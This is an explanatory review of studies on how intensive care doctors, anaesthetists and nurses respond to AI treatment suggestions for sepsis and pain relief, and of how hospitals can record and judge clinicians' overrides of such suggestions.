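Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians at a US academic hospital system to think aloud as they chose treatments, which gives a better view of how doctors use advice. Each clinician saw four patients taken from real records. They had no advice for the first patient, a written suggestion for the second, an explanation of the patient's state for the third, and a ranked chart of alternative treatments for the fourth. The researchers picked moments when the rebuilt AI Clinician disagreed with what most doctors had done.

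Clinicians chose the same combination as the software 42 per cent of the time when they saw its advice and 33 per cent of the time when they didn't, so most of the matches would probably have occurred anyway. They rated the software as more useful when its advice came with explanations, but explanations didn't raise the matching rate. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, however, so growing familiarity with the software could account for some of the better ratings.

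From the recordings, the researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7 | Made every decision without being swayed |
| Negotiated | 12 | Took up parts of some suggestions and changed or postponed the rest |
| Considered | 3 | Accepted a suggestion whole or rejected it whole |
| Relied | 2 | Accepted at least part of every suggestion |

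Clinicians negotiated in several ways. One first accepted a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another agreed in principle with a small dose of norepinephrine but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours. A third had already decided to give fluid and was happy to let the software set the amount.

These are mostly modifications, but a log might show the clinician who waited two hours as overriding the suggestion at noon and following it at four o'clock. Even the clinicians who negotiated made half their decisions without influence from the software.

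Several rejections were based more on convention than on a demonstrated error. Eight clinicians expected the software to follow the standard guidelines, and one said of sepsis patients, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." Yet some evidence suggests that early vasopressors help, so these clinicians may have rejected good advice. Eleven clinicians had a stronger objection, that the software lacked information they wanted, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which shifts blood towards the heart and shows whether fluid is likely to help.

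### Unsafe suggestions in a simulated intensive care unit

Testing whether doctors stop dangerous advice requires advice that most specialists would agree is dangerous, so Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) wrote their own for *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe suggestions and two with unsafe ones.

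The unsafe suggestions involved extreme doses, a kind of error that researchers had already tried to train the AI Clinician not to make. In one scenario, the suggestion was to increase vasopressor dramatically for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. The doctors prescribed doses, saw the suggestion and could then change their prescriptions. Finally, they said whether they would stop the suggestion if a machine were about to carry it out.

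The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe suggestions and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports that doctors rejected 92 per cent of unsafe suggestions, but that figure includes doctors who asked for senior help instead of stopping the suggestion. A senior colleague would probably have caught the error, if one was available. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases and senior doctors in 28 per cent.

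Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe suggestions in this experiment, where a third of all suggestions were unsafe. Suppose that on a ward only 50 in every 1,000 were unsafe. If doctors rejected safe and unsafe suggestions at the same rates as in the experiment, they would stop about 42 unsafe ones and about 276 safe ones, so only 13 per cent of their rejections would concern unsafe advice. Some of the other rejections could still be sensible, because a safe dose isn't necessarily the best one. But a hospital couldn't take a rejection as proof that the software had made a dangerous mistake.

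Asking only whether a doctor would stop a suggestion also misses its effect on the dose. The researchers measured influence as

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (suggested dose − initial dose)

A doctor who plans to give a vasopressor at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, sees a suggestion of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has an influence score of 0.2. This doctor has rejected the suggestion but still nearly doubled the planned dose. In the experiment, vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 after an unsafe suggestion and 0.01 after a safe one. The doctors who changed their plans most after unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

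In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse, played by a researcher, followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, first stopped the unsafe suggestion and then accepted it. With so few doctors, the true rate could plausibly be anything up to about 13 per cent. A real nurse whom the doctor knows and respects might also be more persuasive.

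The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the suggestion itself. Doctors fixated on each type of explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the sample was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

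Festor and colleagues also report that doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. The doctors may still have checked the advice against the patient from memory, since they had just examined the patient. But the results provide little evidence that doctors will use an explanation to work out why a suggestion is dangerous. An extreme dose may be enough to warn them without an explanation.

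### Plausible but poor advice

Doctors are much less likely to notice when a suggestion is reasonable but not the best available. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines how doctors respond to such advice, using a different model from the AI Clinician. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar cases in its records and groups them by treatment. The 12 possible treatments combine four fluid options (including drugs that remove fluid) with three vasopressor options. The model recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest death rate.

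A recommendation can be based on only a few patients. Suppose that 40 of the 100 similar patients received some fluid and one vasopressor, and 8 of them (20 per cent) died. Another 25 received the vasopressor without fluid, and 4 of them (16 per cent) died. The software would recommend withholding fluid, but one more death among those 25 patients would have erased the difference.

The researchers first tested the software on the records of 6,928 patients whose data hadn't been used to train it. They used a method that gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the software would have recommended. On a scale where survival adds 15 points and death subtracts 15, the software's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). They then looked separately at complex cases, which they defined in four ways.

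| Definition of a complex case | Share of patients | Software's score minus doctors' | Change in that gap compared with other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible treatments differ widely | 40% | −1.43 | −4.83, significant |
| Abnormal results in at least five of eight categories | 21% | −2.98 | −6.00, significant |
| At least four plausible treatments | 16% | −1.70 | −4.78, not significant |
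| Severe organ failure | 26% | +2.37 | −0.14, not significant |

Under two of the definitions, the software's advantage was significantly smaller in complex cases than in simpler ones. It may even have done worse than the doctors, but none of the negative scores in the third column differs significantly from zero.

In the bottom row, severe illness alone didn't seem to make the software less reliable. Yet *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians in which 75 per cent said they would trust AI for stable patients but only 44 per cent for the critically ill. If the sepsis results apply more widely, a very sick patient with an obvious treatment may be a better candidate for such software than a less sick patient whose signs conflict.

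For the experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote six complex cases based on real patients. A panel of five intensive care specialists, who hadn't seen the software's output, rated every possible treatment from 1 to 7. The researchers counted the highest-rated treatment or treatments in each case as optimal.

They then recruited US intensive care doctors, 228 of whom completed the study. Each doctor handled four to six cases and received advice on all but one. Each saw only one type of advice: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. The researchers also estimated how often the doctors would have chosen an optimal treatment if they had always followed the advice.

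| Advice | Optimal choices | Estimated optimal choices if always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors made the optimal choice in 56.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the AI, so they must have replaced many of its poor recommendations with something better. In 1,000 decisions, that is 563 optimal choices instead of 318. Even if the doctors kept all 318 good recommendations, they must have replaced at least 245 of the 682 poor ones with an optimal treatment. If they also replaced some good recommendations with worse choices, they must have corrected more than 245 poor ones.

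Many of the doctors who chose well despite bad advice would have done so without seeing the advice, so careful scrutiny does not explain all 245 cases. Unaided doctors would make 471 optimal choices in 1,000, and by the same arithmetic at least 153 of those choices would come in cases where the recommendation was poor.

The better test of whether the software helped is therefore the comparison of 563 with 471 optimal choices per 1,000, a difference of 92. After correction for multiple comparisons, a difference that large could still be due to chance (p = 0.077). None of the three types of advice significantly improved on no advice. A single recommendation did significantly better than advice on which options to avoid, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.049) in the researchers' preplanned analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings.

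That result is still surprising, because the researchers had expected less directive advice to encourage doctors to think for themselves. Instead, several participants found conflicting options confusing, and 23 of those shown treatments to avoid said they would rather know what to do. Warnings could also mislead doctors. When the software warned against a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent.

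### Whether weak advice prompts a second look

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with a recommendation prompts doctors to reconsider the patient and then adapt the advice instead of accepting it whole. To test this, the researchers put the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They counted a plan as adjacent if it matched the recommendation on one axis and was one step away on the other.

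Doctors who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.0 per cent for unaided doctors. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, which suggests some automation bias. When the advice was poor, doctors who saw it chose plans adjacent to the recommended one 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25.5 per cent for unaided doctors, though this increase could be due to chance. When the advice was good, that share fell from 48.7 to 21.3 per cent. With poor advice, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

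The case of "Margaret Kim", a 63-year-old with a kidney infection, illustrates how doctors can adapt the advice. Her mean arterial pressure was 61 mmHg after a litre of fluid, and she had faint crackles in her lungs, a possible sign of too much fluid. Doctors who saw a recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided doctors to choose to give fluid and add a vasopressor only if the fluid failed. The software couldn't have proposed that plan, because none of its 12 treatments was conditional.

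A simpler explanation is that doctors may just compromise. Suppose a doctor plans to give fluid and one vasopressor, and the software recommends neither. The doctor could move closer to the recommendation by dropping the fluid and keeping the vasopressor. If this compromise happens to be the best treatment, it looks like good judgement. But if the best treatment were more fluid and a second vasopressor, the same compromise would make the decision worse.

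Doctors who cannot recognise poor advice could also produce the pattern in the adjacent plans if they compromise by making a small move towards any recommendation. When the advice was good, nearly half of the unaided doctors were already one step from the recommendation, so a small move would take them onto it. When the advice was poor, most started further away, and the same move would leave them one step from it. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and the results suggest that only about four of the six cases had a poor recommendation, which is too few to know how often the best treatment lies next to a bad suggestion.

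The doctors' comments offer some support for the idea that the advice prompted a second look. Of the 158 who left comments, seven said the advice had made them think harder about the case, and five of those had seen a single recommendation. One wrote that it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". Doctors shown a single recommendation were also more likely to report that it had made them second-guess their plan. But seven is a small share of those who commented, and people often don't know what changed their minds.

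In further work on reasoning cues, Sivaraman and colleagues treat a screen of advice as separate pieces of information, each of which can affect a different part of a doctor's thinking. They observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 doctors to think aloud while using screens with different combinations of eight cues. The cues included unusual features of the case, the treatments other doctors had chosen and the predicted risk under each plan.

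In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, seeing what other doctors had done led many participants to question their first choice, particularly when most of those doctors agreed. Once they were open to alternatives, an unusual feature could help them reassess the patient, and a comparison of risks could help them choose between plans. Advice was least welcome on routine decisions, such as whether to treat low blood pressure at all, and more useful on questions such as how much fluid to give.

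These interviews make the second-look explanation more plausible, but the researchers didn't score the resulting decisions, and a doctor who reconsiders a sound plan can replace it with a worse one. A study testing this explanation would need to have doctors record a plan before seeing the advice, and to include enough cases to distinguish real reassessment from compromise.

### What simulated cases leave out

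Doctors in these experiments had no other patients or tasks to deal with. In the online study by Sivaraman and colleagues, they took a median of 106 seconds per case. Doctors under pressure at work could accept more suggestions without checking them or ignore more of them, but these experiments can't show which.

They also can't show how doctors would respond after a hundred suggestions, because a doctor who has seen only six has had little time to become complacent or fed up. In the simulation suite, the participants knew that researchers were watching them and that the software was unproven, and a third of its advice was unsafe. On a ward where dangerous suggestions were rare, doctors would have less reason to stay alert, so they might stop fewer than 83 per cent of them.

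Each case also ended with a single decision, whereas real treatment for sepsis continues for days. A doctor who is unsure can give a little fluid and check the patient again in an hour. That could limit the harm from a bad suggestion, because the patient's response gives the doctor another chance to notice it. But after a patient has received too much fluid, the AI can make a new suggestion that looks reasonable by itself, and the original mistake may then be harder to spot.

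Suggestions for exact doses may also go to the wrong person. Festor and colleagues point out that intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the infusion. If software suggests an hourly dose, the nurse may be the first to see that it is wrong. In the simulation, the nurse's only scripted role was to argue with the doctor.

Finally, the standard for good advice came from doctors. The panel's specialists had to discuss 28 of their 88 ratings before settling on a score, and in some cases even the best treatment got only 5 out of 7. If software found a better treatment than any doctor would choose, the panel would probably mark it as poor, and a doctor who rejected it would appear to have caught a mistake.

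Only patients' outcomes could reveal such a case. The AI Clinician's developers have taken a step towards clinical use with Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, an observational study planned for four intensive care units in two NHS trusts. According to its protocol, the study aims to confirm that the software is robust and technically reliable. Finding out whether doctors on a busy ward catch its mistakes would take a further study in which they see its suggestions and decide how to respond.

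## Pain relief: dosing suggestions and the lack of an objective measure

Pain has no objective measure comparable to survival, which researchers can count in sepsis studies. An awake patient can rate pain, usually from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst imaginable), and clinicians treat that report as the standard. When the patient is unconscious during surgery, software can use only the body's reactions to injury.

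### Estimating nociception from a finger

Anaesthetists usually judge the need for an opioid from blood pressure and heart rate. Both also change with blood loss, the patient's position and drugs such as beta-blockers, as *Variations of nociception level (NOL®) measurements during robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy* points out.

The Nociception Level (NOL) index, made by the Israeli company Medasense, draws on more signals. *Reduced postoperative pain using Nociception Level-guided fentanyl dosing during sevoflurane anaesthesia* (Meijer, Honing and colleagues, 2020) describes a finger probe that measures the size of the pulse wave, the skin's electrical conductance (which rises with sweating), heart rate and variation in the time between heartbeats. A machine-learning model combines these signals, and how fast they are changing, into a score from 0 to 100.

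Nobody can measure nociception directly, so the developers had no true values to train the algorithm on. They used a stand-in that combined the strength of each stimulus, such as an incision, with the estimated amount of opioid in the patient's body. A high score means the patient is reacting much as earlier patients did to a strong stimulus with too little opioid. The score doesn't measure how much pain the patient will feel on waking.

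Medasense recommends 25 as the threshold for a nociceptive response. *Influence of Nociception Level Monitor (NOL)-Guided Analgesic Delivery on Perioperative Course* (Malachauskiene, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites accuracy figures for a cut-off of 20, at which the index detected 73 per cent of painful stimuli and correctly classed 80 per cent of other stimuli as not painful.

The index does not specify a dose, so a protocol has to. In the trial by Meijer and colleagues, when the index was above 25 for at least a minute, the protocol called for 50 to 100 micrograms of the opioid fentanyl in a patient over 70 kg, and half that in a lighter one. The anaesthetist then waited 5 to 10 minutes before checking the index again. Together, the index and protocol amount to a loose suggestion, because the anaesthetist could give more or less than the stated dose, or give fentanyl when the index was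 below 25.

An anaesthetist may have good reason to withhold an opioid when a nociception monitor's index rises. *The role of intraoperative real-time nociceptive monitoring in individualised anaesthesia and analgesia* (Mogianos and Persson, 2026) lists the depth of anaesthesia and drugs that act on blood vessels among the things that can distort these monitors. A vasopressor, for example, can shrink the pulse wave in the finger, much as nociception does. If the index rises just after a dose of phenylephrine, the patient may not need fentanyl.

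### Less pain in two trials, but not in the others

Meijer and colleagues randomly assigned 50 patients having keyhole or robot-assisted abdominal surgery at two Dutch hospitals. In one group the anaesthetist could see the index. In the other the screen was hidden, and the anaesthetist gave fentanyl when systolic pressure passed 140 mmHg or heart rate passed 90. The patients and the nurses who asked about pain didn't know who was in which group.

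In the recovery room, the median pain score was 3.2 in the index group and 4.8 in the other group, a difference of 1.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 2.7). Eight of the 25 patients in the index group had severe pain at some point, compared with 15 of 25 in the other group. Stress hormones also rose less in the index group. Yet the two groups had received about the same amount of fentanyl, 6.4 and 6.0 micrograms per kilogram.

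Fuica, Krochek and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced postoperative pain in patients receiving nociception monitor guided analgesia*, found a similar result in 75 patients in Jerusalem. Median pain scores were 3.0 with the index and 5.0 without it, and the difference estimated with a statistical model was 1.3 points. Fentanyl doses again hardly differed, at 291 and 273 micrograms. The investigators removed ten patients after surgery because chronic pain or psychoactive drugs should have excluded them from the trial, which is a weakness in such a small study.

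Both teams argue that the index helped anaesthetists give fentanyl to the right patients at the right moments, but neither trial shows that better timing caused the lower pain scores. Meijer and colleagues point out that doses varied much more between patients in the index group, as one would expect if anaesthetists were fitting the dose to the person. Their other measurements fit this explanation less well. When anaesthetists gave fentanyl, the average index was about the same in both groups, although only one group's anaesthetists could see it. Fuica and colleagues found no difference in the average index during surgery, and no significant difference in when patients received their last dose. The trials may have been too small to detect such differences.

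Medasense helped fund the Dutch trial, and one author of the Jerusalem trial worked for the company. *Intraoperative use of the machine learning-derived nociception level monitor* pools the 125 patients from these two trials, so its favourable result isn't independent confirmation.

Investigators in the United States planned a larger trial but stopped it halfway because continuing was unlikely to show a benefit. *Nociception level index-guided intraoperative analgesia for improved postoperative recovery* (Ruetzler, Montalvo and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 72 patients enrolled by then. Patients treated using the index spent about 14 fewer minutes with a reading above 25 and received more fentanyl, a median of 500 micrograms compared with 300. Pain scores in the first hour were almost identical. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.43 points better with the index to 1.58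 points worse, which includes the 1.3-point benefit found in Jerusalem but narrowly excludes the 1.6-point benefit in the Dutch trial.

Patients in the index group also needed less morphine in recovery, a median of 3.3 mg instead of 7.7 mg. This could mean their pain was easier to control, since pain scores tend to even out when nurses give morphine until the pain is tolerable. But by the usual conversion, the extra 200 micrograms of fentanyl they received during surgery equals roughly 20 mg of morphine, so they probably received more opioid overall.

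In the Danish trial by Malachauskiene and colleagues, the index reduced opioid use. The 58 women analysed were having breast cancer surgery with nerve blocks, and anaesthetists adjusted a continuous infusion of remifentanil. The group treated using the index received a median of 0.9 mg of remifentanil, compared with 1.35 mg in the other group, with no significant difference in pain afterwards. They spent slightly more of the operation with inadequate pain control, as the index defines it (10 per cent of the time compared with 7).

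ReachMD's *Nociception-Guided Opioids In Laparoscopic Endometriosis Surgery* (2026) summarises the latest trial, in 111 women who all received a standard combination of pain treatments. Guiding opioid doses by the index changed neither opioid use nor pain scores. Index readings during surgery were also unrelated to pain afterwards. If that result holds up, keeping the index low may not be a useful goal for patients who already receive several kinds of pain relief.

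| Trial | Patients | Opioid during surgery, with index and without | Pain score afterwards, with index and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meijer and colleagues | 50 | Fentanyl 6.4 and 6.0 µg/kg | 3.2 and 4.8 |
| Fuica and colleagues | 75 | Fentanyl 291 and 273 µg | 3.0 and 5.0 |
| Ruetzler and colleagues | 72 | Fentanyl 500 and 300 µg | 4.1 and 4.0 |
| Malachauskiene and colleagues | 58 | Remifentanil 0.9 and 1.35 mg | No significant difference |
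| Endometriosis trial (ReachMD) | 111 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Combining the trials doesn't show a clear effect on opioid use either. Karakaya (2024), in *Does nociception level index-guided opioid administration reduce intraoperative opioid consumption?*, pooled nine trials of NOL with 519 patients and found a small average reduction that could easily be chance. The results varied so much that a future trial could plausibly find a large reduction or a large increase. This makes some sense, because an accurate monitor should lead to higher doses where anaesthetists habitually give too little and lower doses where they give too much. A hospital therefore can't judge the monitor by whether opioid use falls.

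Reviews disagree about whether nociception monitors reduce pain after surgery. *Machine learning augmented interventions in perioperative care* found lower pain scores in the recovery room with NOL, based on 191 patients. *Decision Support Tools for Adjusting Perioperative Opioid Dosing* (Sunde, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2026) covered 11 trials of such monitors and found no significant effect on pain, opioid use or side effects over the first 24 hours. On the most favourable reading of both reviews, NOL may reduce pain for the first hour or two after some operations. *Comparison of different monitors for measurement of nociception during general anaesthesia* (2024), which combined 38 trials of five kinds of monitor, also found little benefit to patients. Only pupil monitoring significantly reduced opioid use during surgery, and those patients took longer to be ready to leave the recovery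 room.

### How often anaesthetists followed the index

To calculate how often anaesthetists followed the protocol, investigators would have to count the times the index stayed above 25 for a minute and record whether the anaesthetist gave the protocol's dose, gave a different dose or waited. Meijer and colleagues don't report these counts. Fuica and colleagues report 117 episodes that could have warranted fentanyl in the index group and 227 in the other group, but not how many of the 117 the anaesthetists treated. Neither trial lists reasons for departing from the protocol, whereas the nine-hospital study of AFM listed reasons for departing from its fluid suggestions.

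In the trial by Ruetzler and colleagues, anaesthetists who could see the index gave much more fentanyl and kept the index lower, which is indirect evidence that they acted on it fairly often. The Danish results are harder to interpret. The protocol set an upper limit and a lower limit of 10, below which a score counted as a sign of too much pain relief. Yet patients spent 66 per cent of the operation below 10 when anaesthetists could see the index and 67 per cent when they couldn't.

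The anaesthetists may have been reluctant to reduce the remifentanil further, or the nerve blocks may have kept the index low whatever the dose. An hourly percentage can't show whether an anaesthetist declined a suggestion or followed it without effect.

This gap also makes the disappointing trials harder to interpret. As with the Hypotension Prediction Index, a trial can fail simply because nobody acts on the number. Ruetzler's trial is the most informative of the five on this point because the anaesthetists clearly changed what they gave, yet patients reported just as much pain.

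### When the patient can answer

Once the patient is awake, an estimate of nociception cannot replace asking them about their pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain, which publishes the standard definition of pain, advises clinicians to respect a person's report of it. Pain and nociception can also differ, since a person can be in severe pain with no visible injury or feel little pain despite being injured.

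Some researchers hope to supplement patients' reports of pain with a monitor. Umar, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Nociception level index as a tool of measuring pain objectively*, tested NOL in 26 awake patients with complex regional pain syndrome, a chronic and often severe condition. They compared the index with the patients' own scores during painful exercises and after treatment with lidocaine. This comparison relies on the patients' reports, so if the index showed 10 out of 100 while a patient reported 8 out of 10, the researchers would have no independent measurement to show that the patient was wrong.

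Even when nurses have a score, they don't dose by it alone. Patients in the index group in Jerusalem reported less pain in recovery but received about as much morphine and similar drugs as the others. Fuica and colleagues attribute this to nurses' judgement of the patient's overall condition. Software that recommended morphine whenever the score passed 4 would often have contradicted that judgement.

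### Policies, prompts and therapy for awake patients

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine* (Lopez-Martinez and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to learn opioid doses from hospital records. The researchers trained a policy on MIMIC-III, the intensive care database that the AI Clinician's developers also used. The policy proposes a morphine dose based on a patient's recent pain scores and physical condition. The researchers tested it only on past records, so no clinician had a chance to follow or override it.

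A policy of this kind needs a reward that weighs pain relief against the drug's risks. Suppose one dose would reduce a patient's pain from 7 to 3 but carries a 2 per cent chance of dangerously slow breathing, while a smaller dose would reduce it to 5 with a 0.5 per cent chance. The better dose depends on whether the 2 extra points of pain relief justify increasing the risk by 1.5 percentage points. Patient records can help estimate the risk, but someone has to decide how much risk a given amount of relief justifies, and a doctor who rejects the suggested dose may simply weigh the two differently.

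Predicting how much opioid a patient will need is also difficult. Sunde and colleagues reviewed seven studies that developed models for the first day after surgery. The models explained only about 10 to 31 per cent of the variation between patients, and none produced a recommended dose.

Hospitals already use simpler prompts when doctors prescribe opioids. In *Clinically Inconsequential Alerts* (2016), Genco and colleagues examined safety alerts in a US emergency department, such as warnings of an allergy or a duplicate drug. Clinicians overrode 96.3 per cent of the opioid alerts. The alerts could not have prevented any of the adverse drug events that occurred, so the high override rate doesn't show that clinicians were careless. These alerts were warnings rather than dose suggestions, so the rate can't predict how often a doctor would reject a well-chosen dose.

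A default quantity is closer to a suggestion. Delgado and colleagues (2018) studied two emergency departments that began to fill in 10 tablets automatically on opioid prescriptions, though doctors could change the number. Prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6 to 43.3 per cent. About half of the 10-tablet prescriptions written after the change would probably have been for 10 tablets anyway, so the default does not account for the full 43.3 per cent.

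Other software identifies patients at risk from opioids. Kim and colleagues describe a system that reads clinical notes and alerts staff when a patient may need an addiction specialist. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 14 to 8 per cent after it was introduced. But the share of patients who saw a specialist hardly changed, from 1.35 per cent before to 1.51 per cent after, and a before-and-after study can't establish that the alerts caused the fall in readmissions.

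The best trial of software-chosen pain treatment in awake patients used cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches ways of coping with pain, rather than drugs. In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette and colleagues (2022) studied 278 people with chronic back pain. The comparison group had ten weekly 45-minute phone sessions with a therapist. In the other group, software chose each week among a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call and an automated message. It based the choice on the patient's step counts and daily reports, and learned which option tended to precede improvement.

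After three months, the software group was doing at least as well in everyday activities, by the trial's preset margin. At six months, 37 per cent of its patients had improved meaningfully, compared with 19 per cent of the others. The software group also needed less than half the therapist time. Letting software decide is easier to justify here than with morphine, because a patient who gets too short a call one week can have a longer one the next. The main results don't show how often therapists or patients would have chosen a different session, so the trial offers little guidance on overrides.

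No published trial appears to have shown clinicians suggested opioid doses for awake patients and counted how often they gave, changed or declined them.

### Why these overrides are hard to interpret

Suppose software suggests 4 mg of morphine for two patients who both report pain of 8 out of 10. One is alert, but the other is hard to wake and breathing eight times a minute. A nurse should override the suggestion for the second patient and give less or none, even though the pain is real and untreated. If the log contains the pain score but not the drowsiness, the two decisions will look inconsistent.

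Pain scores aren't directly comparable between patients. One patient may rate pain as 8 that another would rate as 5, and a patient may report a higher number after learning that nurses give morphine only above 4. A nurse who knows the patient can allow for this. But a nurse who discounts a score may be dismissing real pain, and no blood test or scan can show afterwards whether the nurse was right.

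Past prescribing gives particular reason to worry about the second possibility. *Trends in Opioid Prescribing by Race/Ethnicity for Patients Seeking Care in US Emergency Departments* (Pletcher et al., 2008) found that 31 per cent of white patients with pain received an opioid, compared with 23 per cent of Black patients. Software trained on such records could learn to suggest less for Black patients. A doctor who overrides it may then be correcting a past injustice by raising the suggested dose, or repeating one by lowering a fair suggestion. Comparing override rates between groups of patients can reveal a pattern worth investigating, but it can't show whether any one decision was justified.

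Finally, the patient may be the one who rejected the suggestion. Some patients refuse morphine because it makes them sick, they have been addicted to opioids, or they would rather be clear-headed when their family visits. A nurse who respects that choice will decline the suggestion, and unless the log records the patient's refusal, the override will look like a clinician's disagreement with the dose.

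## Recording overrides and judging whether they were right

A hospital can calculate an override rate from almost any log, but a high rate does not by itself show that the software is bad or the staff are stubborn. Suppose two wards each receive 200 suggestions, 160 good and 40 bad, and each ward overrides 60.

| | Ward A | Ward B | Always following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions overridden (of 40) | 36 | 12 | 0 |
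| Good suggestions overridden (of 160) | 24 | 48 | 0 |
| Override rate | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Patients treated rightly (of 200) | 172 (86%) | 124 (62%) | 160 (80%) |

The bottom row assumes that overriding bad advice leads to the right treatment and overriding good advice leads to the wrong one. If so, ward A's clinicians improve on the software, but ward B's patients would do better if their clinicians never overrode it.

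In practice, a doctor who correctly rejects a dose of norepinephrine may choose another wrong dose. If ward A found the right treatment after only two-thirds of its 36 justified overrides, it would treat 160 patients correctly, the same number as if it had always followed the AI's suggestions. The assumption can also be too harsh, because a doctor who rejects good advice may choose something just as good. If that happened in half of ward B's 48 unjustified overrides, its score would rise from 62 to 74 per cent.

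### Medication alerts and alert fatigue

Most research on overrides concerns medication alerts, which warn a prescriber about problems such as an allergy, a clash between two drugs or an excessive dose. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. Reviewers who checked the overrides against patients' charts judged between 29 and 100 per cent of them appropriate.

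The review includes a real example similar to the two wards. Nanji and colleagues studied outpatient prescribing and found that clinicians overrode 77 per cent of allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers considered 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones. A hospital with these results would need to remove many of the allergy alerts and get clinicians to take the kidney alerts more seriously. If it looked only at override rates, it would treat the two as the same problem.

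The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant warnings that they stop reading them. Suppose a doctor gets 50 alerts in a day and only 2 of them matter. If the doctor dismisses all 50 unread, 96 per cent of the overrides will be appropriate, but the doctor will have missed both important alerts. Poly and colleagues list five studies that looked for harm, and all five found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

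### What to record

The table shows a suitable log entry for an anaesthetist who declines a fluid prompt.

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion, software version and readings behind it | 250 ml of fluid; version 2.1; stroke volume 58 ml | The readings may have been wrong, and a later version might suggest something else |
| Whether anyone saw it | Anaesthetist opened it at 14:03 | An unseen suggestion is not an override |
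| Response and time | Declined at 14:04 | Very fast responses may mean nobody checked |
| Reason | "Surgeon about to release clamp" | The monitor has no access to this |
| Treatment given, from the pump or drug record | Phenylephrine at 14:05 | Declining one treatment often means choosing another |
| Later course | Pressure 78 mmHg at 14:10; no fluid until 15:30 | Shows whether the problem resolved |

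Hospitals can easily forget to record whether anyone saw the suggestion. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of AI Consult, a language-model assistant at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult checks the clinician's notes during a visit and responds with a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up containing advice. Early in the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The software had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, and red alerts did not always appear on the screen, so nobody knows whether the clinician rejected the advice or never saw it.

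It also helps to log the suggestions that the software would have made to clinicians who don't have it. Penda did this by running AI Consult silently for its comparison group. In the first weeks, 35 to 40 per cent of visits by clinicians with the tool ended with a red alert unresolved. The figure was about the same for clinicians who saw no alerts, so the tool was changing very little at that stage. Without the comparison, the figure could have been mistaken for evidence that clinicians with the tool were acting on most of the alerts.

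### Finding out why clinicians override

A menu of reasons produces answers that are easy to count, but many are useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals that offered a menu of eleven reasons. Clinicians chose no reason for 38 per cent of the overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43 per cent, so about four in five entries explained nothing. They typed a comment for fewer than 1 in 200 overrides, and two-thirds of those comments were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

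A hospital could require clinicians to give a reason when they override a suggestion. This would prevent blank entries, and it may be worthwhile for rare overrides that could kill a patient. But if declining a suggestion requires an explanation and accepting it takes one click, some clinicians will accept advice they doubt.

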